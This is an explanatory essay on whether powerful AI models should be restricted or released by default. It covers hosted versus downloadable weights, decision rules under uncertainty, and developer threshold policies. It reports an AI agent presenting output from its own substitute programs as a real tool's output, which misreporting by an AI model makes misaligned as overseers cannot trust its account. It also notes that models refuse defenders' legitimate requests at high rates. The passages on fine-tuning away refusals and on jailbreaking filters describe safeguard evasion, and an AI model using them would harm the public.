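# Treating AI tools as hazardous by default: the precautionary stance and its critics

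## What it means to release or restrict an AI model

The precautionary stance on AI release is the view that developers should restrict a powerful AI model unless there is good evidence that releasing it is safe enough. The opposite view, openness by default, is that a model should be available unless there is good evidence that releasing it is too dangerous. The precautionary stance borrows from the precautionary principle, an older and more general idea that serious possible harm can justify protective action before scientists have established the harm. The two views agree when the evidence is clear, but often it is not. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review initiated by a group of governments, concluded that evidence on the risks of AI is slow to emerge and difficult to assess.

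The dispute goes back to 2019, when the American company OpenAI at first held back the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2. It became much more pressing in 2026. In April the developer Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations. At the end of September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers because the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026).

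### Weights, hosted services and safeguards

A model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the model by running enormous numbers of examples through it and adjusting the weights slightly each time. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing.

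People who can download a model may not be able to afford the hardware to run it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate that the largest version of Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta, needs at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. People who cannot buy the processors can rent them, and smaller models derived from a large one can run on a personal computer.

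Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a file of model weights is both information, which people can copy and pass on, and a tool, which does work on a suitable computer. A developer can let customers use the tool without giving them the information by keeping the file on its own servers and accepting requests over the internet, through a web page or an API (an interface that other software can call). This arrangement is called a hosted service. The developer's machines run the model and send back only the answer.

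Developers add safeguards to stop harmful use, and the most important feature of a safeguard for release decisions is its location. Refusal training is built into the model's weights. The developer trains the model on requests it should decline, which adjusts the weights until the model declines similar requests. The other safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's servers. Filters screen requests and answers, monitoring detects suspicious patterns across a customer's requests, and account checks verify the customer's identity.

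Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without any of that outer layer. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but fine-tuning can undo it. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a small set of examples, and it is far cheaper than the original training. People fine-tune downloaded models for good reasons, such as adapting one to a minority language or to medical notes. If the examples instead show the model complying with harmful requests, the same procedure makes it more likely to comply. Customers of a hosted service have no copy of the weights to modify in this way.

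This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Some hosted services offer fine-tuning, and Solaiman and colleagues noted that it can override a model's safeguards even when the weights have never been released and the customer means no harm. Shevlane proposed that the developer vet each proposed modification. Cleverly worded requests can also bypass hosted safeguards, and Bengio and colleagues found that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Developers of downloadable models have tried to limit what fine-tuning can restore by removing dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities.

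No one has found a way to take back released weights. Websites that distribute models can delete a file, which stops casual users from getting it, but anyone who already has a copy keeps it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible. By contrast, a developer who discovers a problem in a hosted model can fix it for every customer with one update, or switch the model off.

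### One output, two uses

A capability is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives the example of systems that examine software for vulnerabilities.

A model that finds flaws in software can produce information that both maintainers and attackers need. Given the code of a web browser, for example, it might find a function that never checks the length of the text it receives, and write a sample text long enough to make the browser overwrite part of its own memory. The browser's maintainer could use this information to add the missing check and ship a new version. An attacker could use it to build a web page that sends the long text to every visitor who has not yet updated.

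Letting a model describe flaws but forbidding it to write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of them, would also hinder defenders, who use working exploits to prove that a flaw is real and show how urgent the repair is. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said that its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Firefox's maker classified as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and 588 of those flaws were new. OpenAI passed 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers along with proposed patches. These are the company's own counts, but they give an idea of how much material one model can now produce that both attackers and defenders could use.

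Shevlane argued that developers cannot allow only good uses of a system by publishing part of it and withholding the rest, because there is no point at which users have enough "how to" knowledge for the good applications but too little for the bad ones. His example was DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers who worried about offensive output and published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not produce text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the full system.

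He added that AI is dual use on a second level, since people can modify a system built only for good purposes. A model trained only to write repairs would still contain a lot of knowledge about flaws, and fine-tuning could make it exploit them instead. Removing the dangerous material from the training data helps little, because a model without knowledge of flaws would be useless to maintainers too.

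Filters on a hosted service can at least use information about both the request and the account that sent it. But "check this code for weaknesses" looks the same whether it comes from a maintainer or a thief. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders have run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

Whether an AI tool that finds software flaws helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who acts first. Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, regarded the balance as uncertain. A defender can find a flaw and patch it before anyone attacks, but defenders in critical sectors, unlike attackers, hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks.

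### Degrees of access

"Release" covers several different acts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) examined systems announced between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Staged release is a schedule for moving through the levels, and the difference between a web page and an API matters little here. Fully open release adds the training data and code to the weights, which matters a great deal to researchers who want to reproduce a model, but the developer has already lost control once the weights can be downloaded. Solaiman treated who gets access as a separate choice, which she called gating. Together, her distinctions yield four degrees of release, which are enough for most of the argument about defaults.

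| Degree of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do | Who could use the flaw-finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Nothing, or selected demonstrations | Everything | The developer's own staff |
| Vetted users | Answers, sometimes with looser filters | Choose the users, watch them, cut them off | Approved maintainers and security firms |
| Any customer of a hosted service | Answers, with the filters on | Watch use, tighten filters, close accounts | Any programmer, and any attacker who gets past the filters |
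| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Publish a better version and hope people switch | Anyone with the hardware, unobserved |

All four were in use by about 2022, and the lower three rows have recent examples in or near cybersecurity. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved defenders two levels of access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the first, Daybreak Blue, as general-purpose models with safeguards "tailored to authorized defensive security work". Axios described it as the model GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. The second, Daybreak Red, offers models trained specially for security work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes an equivalent programme with three tiers, which also loosens the filters on requests from people who pass stricter checks.

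Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, one row down, is available to the public. It blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and routes them to a different model (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Kimi K3 is at the bottom because the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights on 27 July 2026 (*Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026).

Shevlane calls the controlled middle of this range structured access. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls, which is why he preferred hosted services to software on the user's own machine. In one example of narrow access, a security product built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 gives the user only certain outputs, such as a vulnerability or a patch, and the model rejects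 requests to carry out an attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*. The product is still dual-use because attackers also look for vulnerabilities, so it becomes more important to check who the customer is and whose code they are scanning.

Gating works poorly for downloads. A developer can send weights only to approved researchers, but it cannot see whether those researchers share them. Solaiman cited the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose makers started with hosted access and planned to release the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

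More access generally means more risk of misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reached that conclusion in *How Does Access Impact Risk?* after six months of working groups, interviews and a survey, so it rests on expert judgement, not a count of harms. More access also has benefits that the table leaves out. Solaiman's gradient shows that outside auditing and research get easier as systems open up, and she cited the concentration of power in a few rich companies as a leading reason to open them.

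### Defaults

A default is a rule for what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Courts routinely use such rules, called presumptions. *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics* (Crummey, 2025) describes them as practical instructions for how a decision-maker should proceed until someone meets a particular burden of evidence. A judge can apply the presumption of innocence without believing that the accused is innocent, just as someone can restrict a model by default without believing that it is dangerous.

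Suppose two members of a company's release board, Ruth and Daniel, must decide whether to open the flaw-finder to any customer of its hosted service. They have read the same file. The model found 200 unknown flaws in common software during testing, and its filters withstood two weeks of attempts to break them. No one can tell whether maintainers would patch flaws faster than attackers would exploit them. Ruth and Daniel both estimate a one-in-five chance that opening the service would do more harm than good.

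Ruth holds the precautionary stance. She would open the service if the evidence brought that chance below one in twenty, and it has not, so she votes to restrict. Daniel holds openness by default. He would restrict the model if the evidence pushed the chance above one in two, and it has not, so he votes to open. The figures are invented, but the structure is general. Write *p* for the chance that release does more harm than good, *a* for Ruth's threshold and *b* for Daniel's, with *a* smaller than *b*:

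- Ruth releases only if *p* < *a*.
- Daniel restricts only if *p* > *b*.
- They disagree whenever *p* lies between *a* and *b*.

Evidence could still change either vote. If a tester broke the filters in an hour and *p* rose to 60%, Daniel would vote with Ruth. If maintainers had already repaired 195 of the 200 flaws and *p* fell to 3%, Ruth would vote with Daniel. Their rules differ in who bears the burden of proof. Ruth's rule places it on the people who want release, and if they can't meet it, maintainers go without a useful tool. Daniel's rule places it on the people who want restriction, and if they can't meet it and the model is dangerous, users of unpatched software are harmed.

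An expected-value calculation is enough if the board trusts its estimate of one in five. It can find the value of *p* at which the possible harm and benefit balance, compare its estimate with that value, and act accordingly. But if one honest estimate is 2% and another is 60%, and no test available this month will narrow the gap, the board will have to vote on the basis of something other than *p*.

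Neither of them has to pick one default for every row of the table. Daniel could, without contradicting himself, presume in favour of opening a hosted service, which the company can reverse next week, and against publishing the weights, which it can't.

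## The precautionary principle and its rivals

Environmental regulators faced the problem of Ruth and Daniel's board long before AI developers did. They had to decide what to do about a pesticide or an additive while toxicologists still disagreed, and they had often waited too long. By the time scientists established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives such cases as a main motive for the precautionary principle. West Germany built its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003), an American legal scholar and the principle's best-known critic, reported variations on the idea in at least fourteen international documents.

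### Harm, evidence and action

The principle comes in many versions, and people who argue about it are often arguing about different ones. The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in all of them, as Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain. A damage condition specifies how bad the possible harm must be. A knowledge condition specifies how much evidence must connect the activity to the harm. A remedy specifies what to do when both conditions hold. Put together, they make a conditional:

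> If the activity could cause harm of kind *D*, and the evidence for the link reaches level *E*, then take action *R*.

Changing what the letters stand for produces a new version of the precautionary principle. *D* might be catastrophic damage or any harm. *E* can range from strong precedent to the mere fact that nobody has ruled the harm out. *R* might be a ban, a delay or a grant for more research.

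Two texts dominate the literature on the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against "threats of serious or irreversible damage". About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* at a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin. It covers any threat of harm to human health or the environment, calls for precautionary measures even when some causal links remain unproven, and puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity.

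| Version | Harm | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 (weak) | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Anything short of full certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 (stronger) | Any threat to health or the environment | Some causal links unproven | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
| The version Sunstein attacks (strongest) | Any possible risk to health, safety or the environment | Minimal scientific plausibility | Regulate, even at high cost |
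| Precautionary stance on AI | Harm that would make release not safe enough | No good evidence that release is safe enough | Restrict access |

The Rio version requires very little. Turner and Hartzell point out that a company can comply with it while taking no precautions, so long as it doesn't use scientific uncertainty as its excuse. Sunstein calls weak versions like this one truisms, though useful ones, because industries do demand certainty before they will accept regulation. Daniel could accept the Rio version, since his threshold of one in two is far short of proof.

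Ruth needs the Wingspread sentence about the burden of proof, and how much it helps her depends on what the proponent has to show. According to an article in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proponents must prove safety to some threshold, such as Ruth's one in twenty. Critics often assume that proponents must prove it with certainty, which the article calls a misconception. It also reports an argument about incentives that matters a good deal for AI. A company has a reason to test its product if it has to show that the product is safe, but it may prefer not to look for dangers if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise.

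The remedy a precautionary rule requires matters as much as who bears the burden of proof. Sunstein borrows a classification from the law professor Richard Stewart, whose "prohibitory" version bans an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk. Stewart's "best available technology" version requires the best protective equipment for such an activity. The prohibitory version would keep the flaw-finder inside the company, while the technology version would let the company offer it as a hosted service behind the best filters anyone can build. Sunstein adds a version that only requires people to disclose the risks they create, which for a developer would mean publishing its test results. A person can accept one of these precautionary versions and reject the others.

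### Risks on both sides

Sunstein set out to refute a version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. His complaint was that it "leads in no direction at all", not that it makes society too timid. The principle requires action against any minimally plausible risk, but restricting an activity also creates such risks. It therefore forbids the activity, the restriction, and every half-measure in between.

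The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Sunstein supports with many cases. Some involve lost benefits. When a government requires lengthy testing of new medicines, it protects patients from bad drugs but delays their access to good ones. Other cases involve substitute risks. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. When American regulators proposed a tighter limit on arsenic in drinking water, it was estimated to cost more than $200 million a year and save anywhere from five lives a year to more than a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close small water companies and send their customers to private wells, where arsenic levels could be far higher.

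Withholding an AI model that finds software flaws causes harm in two ways. A hospital keeps running software with a vulnerability that the model would have found, and the software's maintainers may turn to a rival model with weaker filters.

Sunstein argues that many people still find the principle helpful because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind. This could distort a release decision. If criminals use a released model to break into a bank, journalists will name the model, but if criminals break into a hospital through a flaw that an unreleased model would have caught, journalists will write about the hospital and not the model.

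Manson made a similar objection to what he called the "catastrophe principle", which requires precaution whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He argued that it is always possible that the precaution itself will cause a catastrophe. He compared the principle to Pascal's argument that the mere possibility of hell is reason enough to believe in God. Pascal's critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason.

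These objections succeed against rules that a bare possibility of harm can trigger. They are much weaker against rules with thresholds, and Sunstein himself speaks well of the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, which call for proportionate measures and an examination of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Ruth's rule also withstands the objections, because her *p* is the chance that release does more harm than good on balance, which already takes into account the harm from withholding. But she votes against release when *p* is one in five, even though release then has four chances in five of doing at least as much good as harm, so she still has to explain to Daniel why the bad outcome should get extra weight.

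### Choosing by the worst case

One candidate is maximin, a rule from decision theory under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose that releasing a model yields +100 if all goes well and −10,000 in a catastrophe, that the catastrophe has a probability of 0.1%, and that withholding yields 0 whatever happens. The expected value of release is

0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = 99.9 − 10 = +89.9.

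A board that maximises expected value therefore releases the model, while one that follows maximin compares the worst outcomes, −10,000 and 0, and withholds it. The second board would withhold the model even if the probability of catastrophe were one in a billion, because maximin ignores probabilities. Maximin is absurd as a general rule for living, since nobody who followed it would cross a road to collect a prize.

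Expected value has the opposite weakness, because it needs a probability that the board can trust. Release and withholding have equal expected value when the probability of catastrophe is about 0.99%, and at 2% the expected value of release is −102. If one careful tester estimates 0.1% and another estimates 2%, the board would vote to release on the first estimate and to withhold on the second.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 to use maximin only where it makes sense. Adapting conditions from John Rawls, he limited it to decisions in which:

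- nobody can give reliable probabilities;
- the people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic.

His everyday example is buying insurance. The fourth condition rules out fantasies, and the philosopher Hopster notes that others have called it an "anti-paranoia requirement". Gardiner's rule does not apply to the payoff example as first stated, because the board knows the probability. If the testers' estimates differ as widely as 0.1% and 2%, the rule may apply, depending on how much the board minds giving up the +100.

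Suppose that withholding the model could also lead to catastrophe, with a 0.1% chance that an attacker will exploit a flaw the model would have found in time, causing a loss of 10,000.

| | Neither catastrophe | Misuse of the released model | Attack the model would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −10,000 | +100 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | −10,000 |

The worst outcome is the same in both rows, so maximin no longer decides between them. If the board breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, it releases the model. If somebody argues that the attack would do 10,001 points of harm instead of 10,000, maximin by itself requires release. If somebody else then finds another two points of harm from misuse, it requires withholding again, so the vote now depends on who can describe the slightly worse disaster. Expected value still favours release, by +89.9 to −10.

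Gardiner's restricted version avoids this absurd result, but only because it gives no guidance. The cautious option no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum, so his conditions are not met and the rule does not apply. Steel makes a related complaint in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Gardiner's conditions describe such an easy choice that many rules which usually conflict with maximin agree with it there, so the easy cases do not show what to do in the hard ones. In the first payoff example, a board could use "minimax regret" and choose the option that minimises the largest shortfall from the best it could have done. Withholding risks a regret of 100 and release a regret of 10,000, so this rule also favours withholding.

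In other cases, maximin and minimax regret favour different choices. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The chemical would do 5 points of harm to land animals, and the death of the lake would count as 12. Scientists disagree about whether the treatment would work, whether the lake would recover by itself, or whether it will die in any case. Adding the chemical could result in a dead lake and poisoned animals, at −17, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. But the most anyone could regret about adding the chemical is 5, and the most anyone could regret about doing nothing is 7, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thinks that leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice. Other writers prefer to interpret precaution as minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits,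 so a board told only to be careful could follow either rule.

Another critic argues in *There is no core to precaution* (2009) that Gardiner's rule does not capture intuitions even about the standard cases, and that a handful of practices from navigation capture them better. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a middle course between ignoring the probability and taking it at face value, by showing how to modify worst-case reasoning so that the worst case gets more weight but is not the only consideration. For example, a board could count each catastrophe at ten times its probability. In the first example, release would then score 99 − 100 = −1, and the board would narrowly withhold. That gives Ruth a coherent position, though she would have to justify the factor of ten to Daniel.

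### Making the remedy pass its own test

Steel's reply to Sunstein is more general and, for release decisions, more useful. He first sets aside some quicker answers. One is to ignore any risk whose evidence falls below a fixed standard, but this doesn't help when the evidence for the precaution's own side effects meets that standard. Another relies on the idea that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel objects that a government acts when it imposes a regulation, so harm from the regulation counts as harm the government causes. This objection has less force against a company that decides not to release its own model, because the company is declining to act. If the distinction between doing and allowing matters at all, it supports a developer's restraint better than a regulator's ban.

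Steel's own version starts by ruling out decision rules that treat uncertainty as a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. The decision-maker then specifies the harm, the evidence and the remedy for the case at hand, and must keep them in proportion. Steel defines proportionality by two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

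Steel's main illustration is climate change, according to Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, which Steel counts as a catastrophe. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of the world's output by 2050, which he does not. A rule against risking catastrophe therefore recommends the tax without also recommending against it. Sunstein's paralysis arises only when a remedy threatens harm comparable to the harm it is meant to prevent, and the evidence for both is comparably strong.

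In the two-catastrophe example, "Avoid any option that could lead to catastrophe" fails the consistency test because it rules out both release and withholding. Steel would then raise the evidence required only until the rule gives consistent advice. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* discusses a formulation that requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by which the activity would lead to the catastrophe. Suppose testers have watched the flaw-finder write working attacks on hospital software, while the attack that release would prevent is still a guess. A rule that requires a demonstrated mechanism recommends against release but not against withholding, so it passes the test.

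Suppose instead that the evidence for both dangers is equally good. Then the board cannot justify total withholding, however high or low it sets the evidence bar, and has to change the remedy. It could give the model only to vetted maintainers. If that brings both risks below the bar, restricted access passes the consistency test that full release and full withholding both failed. Even in the easier case, where total withholding passes, efficiency would favour vetted access if it protected the public equally well, because it burdens maintainers less. Steel's principle thus tends to favour the middle of the access table over the extremes, provided that the vetting works.

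Manson complains in his review that Steel never defines "catastrophic", and that Steel's examples don't show how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. The carbon tax passes because Steel says its costs are not catastrophic, but he gives a critic who disagrees no test to apply. Manson also suspects double counting, since Steel allows protective values to influence the scientists' findings, the regulators' choice of rule and the rule itself. An AI developer could do the same by having cautious testers pass a pessimistic estimate to a cautious board that applies a strict threshold, and the combined caution might be excessive even if each step were reasonable.

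Turner and Hartzell raise a problem for any attempt to rescue the precautionary principle by requiring a minimum level of evidence. If the level is low, the principle rules out everything, and if it is high, the principle is useless in the uncertain cases it was invented for. Developers use capability thresholds to try to set a sensible level for AI.

### Ruin

In a 2014 paper, *The Precautionary Principle*, the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and his co-authors agreed that ordinary risks call for cost-benefit analysis. They reserved the precautionary principle for what they called "ruin", meaning harm that is both systemic and irreversible, such as the extinction of humanity.

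A risk of ruin changes the calculation because a ruined player cannot keep playing. Someone who takes a 0.1% chance of ruin each round has a 99.9% chance of surviving one round and a 0.999ⁿ chance of surviving *n* rounds, which drops below one half at round 693 and keeps falling towards zero. An average gain of +89.9 per round is a poor guide, because the average includes rounds that a ruined player never plays. It can be sensible to take a small gamble once and still foolish to keep taking it for ever. LSE's *Risky Business* adds that people cannot calculate anything useful when some of the variables are missing or potentially infinite, and that a system which reaches ruin cannot recover.

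This is a good argument for treating some harms as different in kind, but how far it applies depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether the harm would be ruin. Taleb and his co-authors thought that genetically modified crops met their test and that nuclear power, whose accidents are mostly local, did not. Attacks on unpatched software could be dreadful, but people would eventually repair the software. A model that helped someone build a pathogen capable of ending civilisation could cause ruin. The argument therefore supports a stricter default for some capabilities than for others, but gives little support to a blanket presumption against powerful models.

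The second question is whether the risk stays constant. The chance of survival falls towards zero because every round carries the same danger. If people learned enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the combined chance of ruin over an endless series would stay below 0.2%. If each new model is more capable and no better understood, the chance of ruin rises faster than under the simple formula. Much of the disagreement about AI release is about which of these cases applies. Withholding a tool can also carry a small recurring risk of ruin, if the tool would have helped to stop a pandemic.

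### Principles that favour innovation

The rival principles come from writers who see restriction as the main danger. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, set out the best known in 2014. His *Permissionless Innovation* argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies of any kind unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. They should deal with most problems as they appear, through courts, social norms and education. Thierer's main premise is that people adapt and fix what goes wrong. He also argues that basing policy on fear of the worst outcomes prevents a society from ever reaching the best ones.

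Thierer allows some precaution where the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He is therefore also using Manson's schema, but with much stricter conditions. The requirement that harm be immediate is the most problematic for AI, since a model may do its damage months after release, when somebody works out how to use it. The premise about repair is weakest where developers publish weights, because they can learn from the mistake but can't take back the file.

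Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the transhumanist movement, wrote the "proactionary principle" in 2004 to replace the precautionary one. It places a high value on the freedom to innovate and holds that decision-makers should weigh the harm a restriction would do as carefully as the risks of a technology. He argues that people learn by experimenting, so a rule that forbids experiments until the evidence is in will prevent anyone from gathering that evidence. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants proof of safety before release, because some facts about a model emerge only when many people use it. It is less of a problem for staged release, which is itself a way of experimenting. More also wants known and proven threats to take priority over hypothetical ones. That seems sensible when a city is choosing between cleaning its water and guarding against a hypothetical technology,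 but it means that nobody will have tried to prevent the first disaster of any new kind.

A third rival is the "innovation principle," which Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, applied to AI in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argue that the overwhelming majority of innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should clear the way for new technology and add guardrails where necessary.

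The premise is probably true, and it shifts the burden of proof for an ordinary product, but it does little for one that could cause a catastrophe. In the first payoff example, release goes well 999 times in 1,000, an overwhelming majority. If the loss from the catastrophe rises from 10,000 to 200,000, the expected value of release falls to −100.1, even though release goes well just as often. A frontier model that can write attacks may also belong with a smaller, more harmful set of precedents than "innovations" in general.

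Steel responds to the track record by arguing that history contains many cases in which too little precaution did severe damage and relatively few in which too much precaution blocked a useful technology. Sunstein's point about attention applies here too, since doctors can count the victims of asbestos but nobody can list the patients who would have lived if some medicine had existed. A board can learn little from either record about the particular model it is reviewing.

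### The principle in arguments about AI

Writers on AI fill in Manson's schema in different ways. Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), invoke the precautionary principle by name against the race to build AI agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. They propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals. This is close to one of Steel's sample versions of the principle, in which some evidence of irreversible harm is a reason to switch to a feasible alternative. The proposal largely avoids the paralysis objection, because it keeps many of the benefits of AI. Its weak point is feasibility, since companies want agents that can carry out tasks and may not choose a system that only answers questions.

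The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is much closer to Stewart's prohibitory version. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform people until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. The second condition, public support, recalls the Wingspread demand for a democratic process that includes the people affected, and it doesn't depend on evidence of harm. The ban also covers development, which is much broader than a ban on release, so someone could accept the whole precautionary stance on release and still refuse to sign.

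Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this kind of precaution in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They argue that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. They prefer to build society's resilience and work to reduce the uncertainty. They are filling in the bottom row of the second payoff table with the catastrophes that restriction can cause. A board that leaves these out will always vote to restrict.

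Their recommendation to reduce uncertainty is one Bengio and his colleagues could also accept, and it would help Ruth and Daniel more than another argument about principles. But resilience takes time to build, and a hospital that needs a year to replace vulnerable software is still vulnerable in the week after release, however confident its suppliers are about the long run.

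## Presuming danger when tests cannot rule it out

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a version of Ruth's rule into their policies. Each company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection, and treats a model as having crossed a threshold if its tests cannot rule that out. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, Anthropic had to give stronger protection to any model that had reached a threshold or that it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one.

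The case for such a rule begins with the fact that a capability test can show that a model can write a working exploit, but not that it can't. A model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or some extra training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe risks, therefore treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI tries to raise that bound by testing versions of the model that almost never refuse. It also counts any remaining refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model.

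Unlike Ruth's rule, which determines whether a model is released, the developers' presumption determines only how much protection the model needs. A developer can still release the model once it judges the safeguards good enough, though here too the burden of proof falls on the people who want release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment if it is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and the company's leadership then decides.

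### Four models that the tests could not clear

Anthropic applied the presumption to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The relevant threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests that stand in for weapons work, such as acquiring a virus, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic training, but presumed that it might and released the model to the public under protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3.

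The new safeguards used separate AI models, called classifiers, to check requests and answers as they passed and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, meaning prompting strategies that reliably get past all the safeguards, and let vetted organisations apply for exemptions. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, since a thief is easier to catch when copying such a large file slowly. Anthropic kept the option of returning the model to the lower level, ASL-2, if further testing cleared it.

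Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.

The evidence in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) was mixed. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. It answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. On hard virology questions, the agent did no better than o3. When it could not run a protein-design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's. Seven experts who used the agent for three to five hours each rated its success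 at about 7.7 out of 10, but they also found mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence of danger, but argued that a series of seemingly minor improvements could together push a model over the threshold. This argument is good because a company that only asks whether its new model is much more dangerous than its last one can cross a threshold without noticing. The fixed comparison with 2021 helps prevent that. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the company had turned on its safeguards despite the doubt. Fortune (2025) reported that these included refusals and a system that sends suspicious requests to experts for review.

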